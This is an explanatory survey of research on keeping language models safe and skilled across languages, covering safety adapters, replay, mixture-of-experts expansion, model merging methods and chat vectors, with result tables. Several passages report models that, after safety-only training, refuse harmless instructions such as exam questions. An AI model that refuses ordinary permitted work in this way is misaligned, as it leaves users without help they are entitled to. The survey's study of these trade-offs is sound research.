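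The adapter adds nothing when A maps the input to zero. Suppose W₀ leaves a two-number input unchanged, A is the row (0, 1) and B is the column (3, 0). For the input (2, 0), A gives 0 and the output stays (2, 0). For the input (2, 1), A gives 1, so the adapter adds (3, 0) and the output becomes (5, 1). Ideally, a safety adapter would change the output only for harmful requests.

Developers can train one adapter per language and load the one that matches the user's language. Training the Thai adapter then can't overwrite Hindi skills, because the two adapters share no trainable weights. Alternatively, developers can train a single safety adapter and keep it active for all users.

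Vu and colleagues adapted the per-language design to prompt tuning. They split the 100 added vectors into a language half and a task half, and trained both on unlabelled text in 18 languages. Then they trained a new task half on English summaries, with the English language half frozen, and swapped in the Thai half to summarise Thai. In the 580-million-parameter model, Thai summary quality rose from 17.3 to 21.1 and Russian from 14.3 to 17.8. About half of each gain remained when they kept the English half instead of swapping it. The design did not help the 13-billion-parameter model.

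### Frozen weights do not guarantee preserved skill

An adapter that is always on changes the output in every language, even though the original weights stay intact. In MEUSLI, the speech encoder and language model stayed frozen, but the system still lost its ability to handle Polish because all 28 languages passed through the same trainable module.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* also found about as much forgetting with low-rank adapters as with tuning of all the weights. It describes a wrong-language failure like mT5's. Llama-3-8B was tuned with a low-rank adapter on translation between English and five other languages, then tested on pairs such as German and Czech that were not paired in the tuning data. The share of output in the correct language fell from 85% to 22%. Giving the instruction in the target language during training raised it to 82%,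 without replay or any loss on the trained pairs. Replay may therefore be unnecessary when a model has lost only the cue for which language to write in.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-LPR*, combined frozen weights, added modules and replay. They wanted to teach Qwen1.5-1.8B Greek, Hungarian and Turkish without damaging its English, Chinese and Spanish. Their method has two stages:

1. **Learning.** In each layer, the researchers copy the feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own, five times. The copies are called experts, and the original block stays frozen as a sixth. A small router scores the six for every token and combines the outputs of the best two. The new experts and the router train on 24 billion tokens of the three new languages.
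2. **Review.** Everything except the router is frozen. The router trains on a little text in both the new and the original languages. The original-language text comes to 138 million tokens, or 0.6% of the first stage.

The review stage adds a routing loss, −log G₀(t), for every token t from an original language, where G₀(t) is the router's score for the frozen block. The loss is low when the router sends English tokens to this block, which handled them before. The scores below are averages over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation.

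| Model | Greek, Hungarian, Turkish | English, Chinese, Spanish | French, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| Low-rank adapter (rank 8) | 33.0 | 44.4 | – |
| All weights tuned | 41.1 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| MoE-LPR, no review | 45.0 | 47.1 | – |
| MoE-LPR, review without the routing loss | 45.1 | 51.3 | 44.2 |
| MoE-LPR | 45.1 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

The full method kept 96.6% of the original languages' average score. Without the review, it lost almost 7 points even though the original blocks were unchanged. The router had been trained only on the new languages, so it sent English tokens to the wrong experts. Ordinary replay of less than 1% recovered 4.2 of those points, and the routing loss added 0.8. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which training that updated the whole model needed more than 25% replay to keep a similar share. A router has few weights to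 correct, which helps explain the difference. The review also helped French and Portuguese, which it did not include.

The plain low-rank adapter did worst at both learning and retention. It learned nothing useful from 24 billion tokens and damaged the original languages more than tuning all the weights did. Raising its rank to 64 improved learning but increased forgetting.

Even with the full method, reading scores in the original languages fell from 56.5 to 51.8, a drop that the averages don't show. The team says that inference overhead stays the same, which is true as more experts are added, but each token uses 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 billion in the original model. None of the five tests measures refusals, so the experiment can't show whether a safety-trained model would keep its refusals after such an expansion.

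### Safety as a separate adapter

The poor results for adapters come from training on large amounts of text. Refusal training uses a few thousand examples and teaches a much narrower behaviour, so a small adapter may suit it better. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models, using SFT on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They trained an adapter on these examples alone and compared it with tuning all the weights on the same examples, with and without 12,000 general ones. In the table, the unsafe rate is for jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set, conversation is scored out of 10, and the last two columns are percentages.

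| Model and training | Unsafe rate (%) | Conversation | Exam (MMLU) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, before | 40.1 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety only | 0.1 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, safety and general | 16.3 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Adapter, safety only | 7.8 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before | 18.3 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety only | 0.1 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
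| All weights, safety and general | 15.3 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, safety only | 0.5 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| **Mistral-7B**, before | 56.7 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| All weights, safety only | 0.0 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| All weights, safety and general | 29.4 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| Adapter, safety only | 7.2 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The adapter gave lower unsafe rates than the mixed data in all three models, and it usually preserved skill better. It came close to the original scores on Qwen and Llama but lost 3.4 exam points on Mistral, more than the mixed data did. Training all the weights on refusals alone cut Llama's exam score to 9.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Refusing exam questions would produce such a score, and Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. Much of the adapter's advantage therefore probably comes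 from causing less over-refusal.

The result depends on the training method. Training the adapter with DPO instead of SFT preserved multilingual skill, but Qwen's unsafe rate fell only to 29.4%, compared with 16.0% when DPO tuned all the weights.

Mou and colleagues argue that the adapter preserves ordinary skills because it responds to different inputs than the original weights do. For each weight matrix and the change that training made to it, they found the eight input directions that produce the strongest response, then compared the two sets. The largest similarities were typically below 0.1 for the adapter and above 0.4 for full tuning, where 0 means the directions are at right angles.

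The low similarity is weak evidence, because any update unrelated to the original weights would score about the same as the adapter. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a typical similarity of about 0.016, and the largest value among thousands of such pairs would be roughly 0.07. A weight matrix also responds to many more than eight directions, so ordinary inputs can still trigger the adapter. However, a more direct measurement supports the explanation. The adapter shifted the model's internal activations less than full tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks.

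These skill tests are in English, and the team's main results give no scores by language. The selectivity that protects ordinary skills could also be a weakness in multilingual use. If a harmful request produces different internal activations in Somali than in English, an adapter trained on English jailbreaks may hardly respond to the Somali request.

### Replay and adapters inside multilingual safety training

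The closest thing to replay in multilingual alignment is the small share of English data that Raj and colleagues kept in their Indian-language training. The English data protected the model's choice of language, but the training did not target safety.

Replay can also preserve a model's safety training, with safety examples as the old data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) adds safety examples to harmless tuning data that would otherwise erode a model's refusals. Adding too many made the model refuse harmless questions, so the paper looks for a limited number of the most useful ones. A developer who tunes a safe model on Hindi conversations faces the same trade-off, but would also have to decide whether the safety examples should be in Hindi.

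For multilingual safety training, *Soteria* (2025) finds the attention heads that matter most for each language and tunes only those, about 3% of the model's parameters. The paper reports fewer harmful outputs without a loss of general performance. Unlike an adapter, the method changes the original weights, so developers can't simply switch it off.

*Safety Kernel* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of a safety adapter across languages. It identified neurons involved in safety in six languages and restricted a low-rank update to a set drawn from those neurons. On two sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and a multilingual version of AdvBench, the restricted adapter had the best or second-best average among the safety methods compared. It also lowered the unsafe rate in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which were not used to choose the neurons.

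That is some evidence that harmful requests in different languages activate overlapping parts of a model, as a shared safety adapter requires. However, the effects of ordinary safety training also spread between languages, as they seem to have done to Scottish Gaelic in Aya 101, so the choice of neurons can't account for all the gains in the five extra languages.

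## Mixing data against merging models in six languages

Merging, like a safety adapter, lets developers train safety separately from other skills, so they don't have to fix the share of safety examples before training. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha and colleagues merged two of the checkpoints they had trained from Aya 23 8B, one trained on general data alone and one on safety data alone. They compared the merged model with the one they had trained on the 15% safety mix.

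### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense, because a unit in one network may do a job that a different unit does in the other. Copies tuned from the same model avoid this problem, since each unit largely keeps its role. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on how much worse the average can be:

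$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

The left side is the average model's loss minus the mean loss of the two copies, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The right side grows with the square of the distance between the copies, so if training moves them ten times as far apart, the possible difference in loss is a hundred times as large.

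Fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that SFT typically changed a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining could quickly produce changes of around 0.03.

The bound applies to one loss at a time. On harmful prompts, the safety checkpoint has a low loss and the general checkpoint a higher one, so a merged model with a loss about halfway between the two would satisfy the bound. The theory doesn't imply that a merged model will outperform both of its parents.

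### Four merging methods

Suppose safety training raised one weight by 0.4 and general training lowered it by 0.1. (Real changes are hundreds of times smaller.) Each method combines the two changes differently.

Linear merging takes a weighted average of the checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Both copies started from the same model, so averaging their weights also averages their changes. With equal shares, the merged change is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.15. If the safety checkpoint's share is 0.3, the merged change is +0.05.

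Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats a block of weights as an arrow. The average of two equally long arrows that point in different directions is a shorter arrow. SLERP avoids the shortening by moving along the arc between them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\theta_1 \sin((1-t)\,\Omega) + \theta_2 \sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

Here Ω is the angle between the arrows and t sets how far along the arc to go. At t = 0.5, each checkpoint is multiplied by 0.71 if the arrows are at right angles and by 0.5 if they are parallel. Two lightly tuned copies of one model are almost parallel, so SLERP on their full weights gives nearly the same change as linear merging, +0.15. The method in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) switches to the linear formula when the arrows are almost parallel. The variant in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language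 Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) applies SLERP to the task vectors instead, which can point in very different directions. If the task vectors were at right angles, the merged change would be about +0.21.

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it because plain averaging dilutes important changes with unimportant ones and lets opposite changes cancel. It has three steps:

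1. **Trim.** Compute each copy's task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the shared starting model. Keep the largest changes, 20% of them in the standard recipe, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect.** For each weight, add up the changes that are left and take the sign of the sum.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply by a scaling factor λ and add the result to θ₀.

In the example, the changes sum to +0.3, so the merge uses the positive sign and the merged change is the full +0.4. The general checkpoint does not affect this weight.

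The formula printed in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* instead uses the signs of the weights themselves and counts each model equally, so a weight would become zero whenever two models disagreed on its sign. But the team ran their merges with MergeKit, an open-source library. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, describe its TIES method as working on task vectors, so the results probably reflect the original definition.

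DARE-TIES applies DARE ("drop and rescale") before TIES. DARE sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected size of each change the same. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a tuned model's changes with little loss of skill, though dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling did noticeable harm. They also found that DARE fails when the changes are as large as those from continued pretraining. With p = 0.5, the safety change in the example becomes +0.8 or 0, and the general change becomes −0.2 or 0.

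| Method | Merged change to the example weight |
|---|---|
| Linear, equal shares | +0.15 |
| SLERP on nearly parallel weights, halfway | +0.15 |
| TIES | +0.40 |
| DARE-TIES, p = 0.5 | +0.80 half the time, −0.20 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 |

Aakanksha and colleagues also let the shares vary by layer in every method except linear merging. For example, a setting of [0, 0.5, 1] takes the first layers from one checkpoint, blends the middle layers equally and takes the last layers from the other. These settings can greatly affect results. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), the best results came from taking the middle layers from a specialist model and the first and last from an aligned one.

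This makes it hard to tell whether SLERP itself works any better than linear merging. When Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with a chat model, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on all six tests, as expected from the geometry. A large gap between them in the Aya experiments would more likely come from the layer settings.

### The merged models against the 15% mix

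The table compares the four merges with the 15% mix on the same two measures as before, both relative to the base model. Figures in brackets are differences from the mix, in points.

| | SFT: harm reduction (%) | SFT: win rate (%) | DPO: harm reduction (%) | DPO: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% mix | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Linear | 49.1 (−7.5) | 76.0 (+8.6) | 48.6 (−6.1) | 75.0 (+4.0) |
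| SLERP | 58.2 (+1.6) | 72.6 (+5.2) | 57.8 (+3.1) | 78.0 (+7.0) |
| TIES | 45.2 (−11.4) | 74.9 (+7.5) | 65.1 (+10.4) | 63.6 (−7.4) |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1 (−0.5) | 70.0 (+2.6) | 55.9 (+1.2) | 78.5 (+7.5) |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, but no single model achieved both. The general performance gain came from the linear merge of SFT checkpoints, which reduced harm by 7.5 points less than the mix did. The safety gain came from the TIES merge of DPO checkpoints, which lost 7.4 points of win rate. The strongest evidence for merging is SLERP on DPO checkpoints, which improved general performance by 3.1 points and safety by 7.0.

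The 3.1-point gain is small in practice. It corresponds to a fall in the unsafe rate from about 14.2% to 13.2%, and with roughly 900 prompts per language, a one-point difference could be due to chance. The 7.0-point gain in win rate is about four times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

Averaged over the four methods, merging DPO checkpoints raised harm reduction by about 2 points and the win rate by about 3. Merging SFT checkpoints raised the win rate by 6 points but lowered harm reduction by more than 4. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better after DPO. That is true for safety, although the DPO average doesn't show that TIES had very different results from the other three methods.

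All eight merged models fell between their two parents, the general and safety checkpoints, in harm reduction, as expected from the theory. In win rate, however, five of the eight beat both parents. The linear SFT merge, for example, won 76.0% of its comparisons, while its parents won 70.0% and 64.8%. Song and Zheng note that averaging several checkpoints from one training run tends to give a model that generalises better, and much of the gain in win rate may have the same cause. Training two copies on the same 15% mix and averaging them would test this. If that raised the win rate as much, the benefit would come from averaging rather than from training safety separately.

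The comparison also favoured merging in two ways. The general checkpoint had trained on 60,000 pairs, while the 15% mix contained only 30,000 general pairs, so the merged models drew on almost twice as much data in total. The team also tried five blending ratios and picked the best merge, but the paper describes no similar search over data mixes and no separate set of prompts for making that choice.

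Aakanksha and colleagues rank the merges by the average of their two gains over the 15% mix. SLERP on DPO checkpoints scores about 5, but the unmerged DPO checkpoint trained only on safety data scores almost 9, because it removed 13.5 points more harm than the mix and had a win rate 4 points higher. A developer who trusted only these two tests would skip merging and release the safety-only model. The main reason not to is over-refusal, which neither test measures. Merging with a general checkpoint might reduce over-refusal, but the team did not check.

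Training on mixed data has beaten merging in other tests. When Yadav and colleagues tuned T5-Large, an older language model, the separate task models averaged 88.8% on their own tasks and a single model trained on all the data scored 88.1%. Simple averaging of the separate models scored 59.6%, and the best TIES merge scored 76.9%. Each merged model had to match specialists on unrelated tasks, whereas the Aya models only had to write better answers than an older checkpoint, which is an easier goal.

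### How much weight to give safety, and when to merge

Increasing the safety checkpoint's share in a linear merge removed more harm but lowered the win rate. Even at a share of 0.3, the merged model removed more harm than the 15% mix, and it had a higher win rate than the mix at every share tested.

This conflicts with the main results, in which linear merging removed less harm than the mix under both SFT and DPO. Both findings can hold if the main linear merges used a safety share below 0.3 or a different pair of checkpoints. If the test of shares is right, linear merging with a well-chosen share beats the mix on both measures, and SLERP's lead in the main table comes mostly from the settings.

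The team also tested whether to merge before or after DPO, using SLERP each time.

| Order of training | Harm reduction (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then merge | 58.2 | 72.6 |
| SFT, then DPO, then merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| SFT, then merge, then DPO | 61.2 | 74.0 |

Aakanksha and colleagues prefer merging before DPO because it reduced harm the most. But its win rate was 4 points lower than when merging came after DPO, and the average gain over the mix was about the same for both orders. Merging first has a practical advantage, since developers run DPO once on the merged model instead of once on each parent.

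### The languages that lost

The averages hide large differences between languages. Each cell below gives the 15% mix's score, then the SLERP merge's, in percent.

| | SFT: harm reduction | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.1 → 64.4 | 69.5 → 72.5 | 68.8 → 56.1 | 74.0 → 81.0 |
| Hindi | 47.3 → 65.1 | 67.0 → 64.5 | 42.7 → 61.1 | 61.0 → 69.0 |
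| Arabic | 57.2 → 55.7 | 69.0 → 78.5 | 57.9 → 61.8 | 71.5 → 79.5 |
| French | 51.4 → 56.4 | 68.5 → 72.5 | 42.2 → 55.4 | 73.0 → 77.5 |
| Spanish | 53.5 → 51.4 | 68.5 → 78.5 | 54.9 → 49.6 | 78.0 → 84.0 |
| Russian | 58.1 → 56.1 | 62.0 → 69.0 | 58.1 → 62.9 | 68.5 → 77.5 |

Under DPO, SLERP raised the win rate in all six languages, but harm reduction fell by 12.7 points in English and 5.3 in Spanish. Safety improved most in Hindi and French. Under SFT, safety fell in four of the six languages, and the small average gain came almost entirely from Hindi.

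English fared worst on safety. All eight merges, with either kind of checkpoint, removed less harm in English than the 15% mix did. The linear merge of DPO checkpoints removed only 33.4%, less than half as much as the mix. It also removed far less than either of the two checkpoints it combined. The general checkpoint removed 59.1% of English harm without any safety data, and the safety checkpoint removed 76.4%. The theory doesn't obviously explain this, because averaging two fairly cautious models should give a fairly cautious one. The paper's text puts the English decline at 24.9 points, but its scores by language imply 35.4.

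Merging did make protection more even. Under DPO, harm reduction ranged from 42% to 69% across languages for the mix and from 50% to 63% for SLERP. A developer worried about Hindi speakers might accept the English loss, but the same team prefers to judge merges by their averages, which would not show this tradeoff.

All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, six widely spoken languages and one judge, GPT-4, which had understated harm in the team's earlier check against native speakers. Training on the 15% mix damaged translation more than any other skill, but the experiments include no translation scores for merged models, so it is unclear whether merging preserves translation any better.

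### Merging one model per language

Aakanksha and colleagues also split the training data by language instead of by objective. They used SFT to train six copies of Aya 23, each on data in one language with 15% safety examples. They then merged the copies with TIES, which gives the same result regardless of the order of the models. Compared with one model trained on the same mix in all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more, and its win rate was 3.8 points higher.

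TIES had reduced harm less than any other method when it merged a general and a safety SFT checkpoint. It probably did better here because every language's copy had learned to refuse, so the six sets of weight changes were more alike in how they affected refusals.

Merging only the English, French and Spanish copies worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points in harm reduction and 6 in win rate. The team attributes this to interference between languages, which could come from how TIES handles changes with opposite signs. If one copy raises a weight by 0.4 and five others lower it by 0.1 each, the sum is negative, so TIES drops the increase and the merged change is −0.1. Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts become more common as more models are merged. But the three languages are also closely related and well resourced, and the paper does not make clear whether both merges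 were scored on the same languages.

In the later *Merge and Conquer* (2026), models merged for several languages also usually scored lower in each language than a merge made for that language alone, though they improved on the original instruction-tuned models in almost every language. *Model Merging* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which a merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat all four on ARC, the school science test. Dutch, which began with the lowest score, rose from 50% to 69%, and English rose by 4 points. The blend was found by evolutionary search, which takes far more trial and error than a fixed formula.

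### Aya Expanse

Cohere then used merging to build two released models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, for 23 languages. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes merging models during SFT and again after each round of preference training.

Merging works best when the copies of the model differ, but a copy trained on a single language doesn't benefit from data in related languages. As a compromise between one copy per language and one copy for all, the team trained each copy on a group of related languages. They added English, Spanish and French to every group so that the copies would have something in common.

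They tried all four merging methods and chose weighted linear averaging throughout because it was the most consistent. Some of the same researchers had just recommended SLERP, but the choice fits the suspicion that layer settings explained much of SLERP's lead.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B rose at each stage, on 500 difficult prompts translated into 23 languages.

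| Stage | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, the previous model | 39.1 |
| New SFT, with training answers chosen from several models | 48.2 |
| After merging | 53.3 |
| After preference training, with further merging | 60.4 |

Merging at the SFT stage added 5.1 points. The gains from merging were up to three times as large at 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the first experiments may understate the benefits of merging because they used a small model.

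A gain of that size could disappear with a different judge. GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter model a win rate against Gemma 9.3 points higher than GPT-4o did, so the team reported GPT-4o's lower figures. Using the same judge before and after merging removes part of this problem, but merging could still raise the score by producing a style the judge favours.

On FLORES, the new model translated slightly better than Aya 23, scoring 57.2 against 55.3. The pretrained model and most of the training recipe had also changed, so the result shows only that developers can merge repeatedly and still get a model that translates well. The recipe included safety tuning, but the evaluation does not cover unsafe answers or over-refusal.

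More recent work from Cohere gives little support for always using the same merging method. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) made 240 pairwise merges of 7-billion-parameter models specialised in code, mathematics, retrieval or multilingual tasks. Linear merging was best in 96 cases, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56. The near-even split between linear merging and SLERP would be expected if the two often produce almost the same model.

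SimMerge trains a small predictor to choose a merging method by comparing two models' weights and their outputs on sample prompts. The resulting merged models closed 65.0% of the gap between a non-specialist and the specialist on the specialist's task, compared with 41.8% for the best fixed method. Merging therefore usually loses part of each specialist's skill, even with a well-chosen method. The SimMerge experiments did not test safety.

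### Merging to save training costs

Merging may also make a multilingual model cheaper to maintain. If a company's Japanese answers are poor, it can retrain only the Japanese copy and merge again. Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the savings in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*. They trained a separate low-rank adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on each of five languages (English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese), merged the adapters, and compared the result with one adapter trained on all five languages.

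| | Trained on all the data | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (similarity to a reference, 0 to 1) | 0.835 | 0.836 |
| Commonsense reasoning (accuracy, %) | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment (F1 score, 0 to 1) | 0.750 | 0.724 |
| Time for first training | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Cost of first training | $113 | $107 |
| Time to update one language | 3.8 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Cost to update one language | $120 | $32 |

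With merging, the first round of training took less time because the adapters trained in parallel, but it cost almost as much. Merging saved more on updates. In a larger test on the company's own data, an update cost $645 with merging and $1,717 without.

The sentiment score fell mainly because of English. An English-only adapter scored 0.791 and the adapter trained on all the data scored 0.759, but the merged adapter scored 0.651. Retraining the English adapter with 5,000 more examples and merging again raised this to 0.684. Dmonte and colleagues suspect that merging is less suited to tasks with few possible answers. This might also apply to refusal, which is close to a yes-or-no choice, but the study did not test safety.

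Dmonte and colleagues abandoned linear merging early because it produced incoherent answers, whereas the Aya Expanse developers relied on it. Dmonte's team describes its linear method as task arithmetic, which can add weight changes at full strength instead of averaging them. Adding five adapters that way could change the weights far too much.

### Translation models that did not survive merging

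The clearest failures come from translation. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, tuned Qwen2.5-3B on translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, with 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each language. They trained a separate model for each direction, then merged them in several ways. They also trained single models on all the data together. They ran a further test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already translated better.

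The scores below are BLEU scores averaged over four languages. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. SCE, a newer method that also filters out conflicting changes, produced the best merge.

| Direction | Original model | Separate models, each on its own language | One model trained on all the data | TIES merge | Best merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
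| English into Indian languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| English into German, French, Arabic, Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.9 |

When all the models wrote in English, merging beat training on the combined data, though the merged model scored about a third lower than the separate models. Merging failed when each model wrote in a different language. TIES, the method that had worked for the six Aya language copies, left the model worse than before any training. Merging even two models, one from English to Tamil and one from Tamil to English, cut the English-to-Tamil score from 12.6 to about 1.

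To find the cause, Gain and colleagues compared the models' internal representations layer by layer. The separately tuned models used almost the same neurons, so languages had not moved into different parts of the network. The difference was in the last layer, where similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.78 to 0.89 between models that all wrote in English, but only 0.10 to 0.25 between models that wrote in different Indian languages. Averaging their last layers therefore blended incompatible ways of producing text. Consistent with this, restoring the last five layers from the right language's model doubled the best merge's average score, though only to 7.2.

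Merging low-rank adapters worked even worse. The separate adapters translated from English into the Indian languages almost as well as fully tuned models, with an average score of 18.0, but they scored below 0.1 after merging. Dmonte and colleagues' adapters still worked after merging, but they were trained on only 3,000 to 5,000 examples per language and so had probably changed the original weights much less.

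These results help explain why merging worked for Aya. The general and safety checkpoints both wrote in the same six languages, like the translation models that all wrote in English. The six single-language copies were closer to the case where merging failed, but Aya 23 could already write all six languages, and the copies needed only light training. Merging also did less damage with a strong starting model in the test with German and French. Telugu is the nearest comparison for a language that the base model can barely write. When translating into Telugu, the original model scored 0.6, the tuned model scored 15.6, and the best merge scored 0.5.

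## Merging a language-adapted model with an aligned one

In the translation experiments, merging did the most damage in languages that the starting model could barely write. Developers usually address that weakness by continuing pretraining on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens of plain text in the new language. Plain text contains few instructions and almost no refusals, so this training weakens a chat model's ability to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a base model never had those abilities. Either way, developers would normally need SFT and preference data in the new language, and languages such as Chichewa or Basque have very little. Merging the adapted model with an existing chat model lets them use that model's alignment instead.

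### Adding a chat vector

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, treated alignment as a task vector. They subtracted the weights of a pretrained model from those of its chat version, then added the difference to a copy that had been through continued pretraining in another language:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the chat model and 1.5 after continued pretraining. The chat vector for that weight is +0.3, and adding it to 1.5 gives a merged weight of 1.8. This takes almost no compute, but it assumes that the changes that turned the base model into a chat model will have the same effect after continued pretraining has changed the surrounding weights. Continued pretraining can move the weights more than ten times as far as SFT does, so the assumption needs testing.

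The team tested the vector on two Chinese versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They trained the first on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and the second was the public model Chinese-LLaMA. They compared the vector with SFT on Chinese prompt-answer pairs. For their own model, they used about 80,000 pairs, mostly written by GPT-4. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 everyday questions, with its own answers as the standard for 10 out of 10. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged answers to 200 Chinese prompts on each of seven topics, such as insults and crime. The unsafe rates below are averages over the seven topics.

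| Model and treatment | Conversation (0 to 10) | Unsafe rate (%) | Safety prompts answered in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama 2**, SFT | 6.13 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| SFT, then chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Chat model adapted to Chinese, then SFT | 6.46 | 7.9 | 99.9 |
| **Chinese-LLaMA**, SFT | 7.58 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
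| Chat vector at half strength | 4.61 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| SFT, then chat vector | 7.86 | 0.6 | 48.1 |
| SFT, then chat vector at half strength | 7.89 | 0.4 | 100 |

On the team's own model, the vector gave a lower unsafe rate than SFT without any Chinese alignment data. Adding the vector after SFT also worked better than running the same Chinese training on the chat model, which suggests that alignment survives better if developers add it last.

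The language of the replies weakens part of this result. With the full vector and no SFT, Chinese-LLaMA answered only a fifth of the safety prompts in Chinese, and the team found that such models tended to switch to English. An English reply can count as safe but is of little use to someone who reads only Chinese. Halving the vector restored the Chinese answers but raised the unsafe rate from 0.7% to 16.2%. Only the models with SFT reliably gave safe answers in Chinese, so the version of the method that needs only plain text in the target language, and no instruction data, was unreliable.

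The chat vector protected English. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the original chat model scored 7.91 on the English questions. Continued pretraining and SFT in Chinese cut this to 1.64, while continued pretraining plus the chat vector scored 7.04. On the Chinese questions, the model with the chat vector scored slightly higher than the one with SFT (6.58 against 6.33). Huang and colleagues say the vector also preserved knowledge, because exam accuracy in Traditional Chinese went from 25.9% to 26.9%. But the exam has four options per question, so neither model did much better than guessing, and there was little knowledge to preserve.

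The method also worked on a Korean Llama 2, which scored 6.08 with the vector and 4.15 with SFT. For a Mistral model whose makers had enlarged its vocabulary, the team had to leave out the layers that read and write tokens because those layers no longer matched. The team ran no human evaluation. They also could not compare the vector with preference training on the same data, because Meta had not released its data for Llama 2.

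### BYOL and the choice of merging weight

In *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) applied a related recipe to Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and Māori. They started from Gemma 3 and trained a language expert for each, first with continued pretraining on 433 million tokens for Chichewa or 745 million for Māori. The pretraining data was equal parts real text in the target language, machine translations of English text, and English. They then ran SFT in both English and the new language, using mostly translated instructions.

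They then added two changes to the pretrained Gemma model, each with its own scale:

$$M = G_{\text{PT}} + \alpha\,(G_{\text{IT}} - G_{\text{PT}}) + \beta\,(E - G_{\text{PT}})$$

G_PT is the pretrained Gemma, G_IT is Google's instruction-tuned version and E is the language expert. With α and β both set to 1, this is the chat vector method, which applies both changes in full. Zamir and colleagues instead required α and β to add up to 1. Writing λ for β, the pretrained model cancels out:

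$$M = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{IT}} + \lambda\,E$$

The method is a linear merge of two tuned models. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.6, the weight becomes 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.42, compared with 1.8 under the chat vector. The merge applies only part of each model's change, which lowers the risk of pushing weights too far but weakens both skills.

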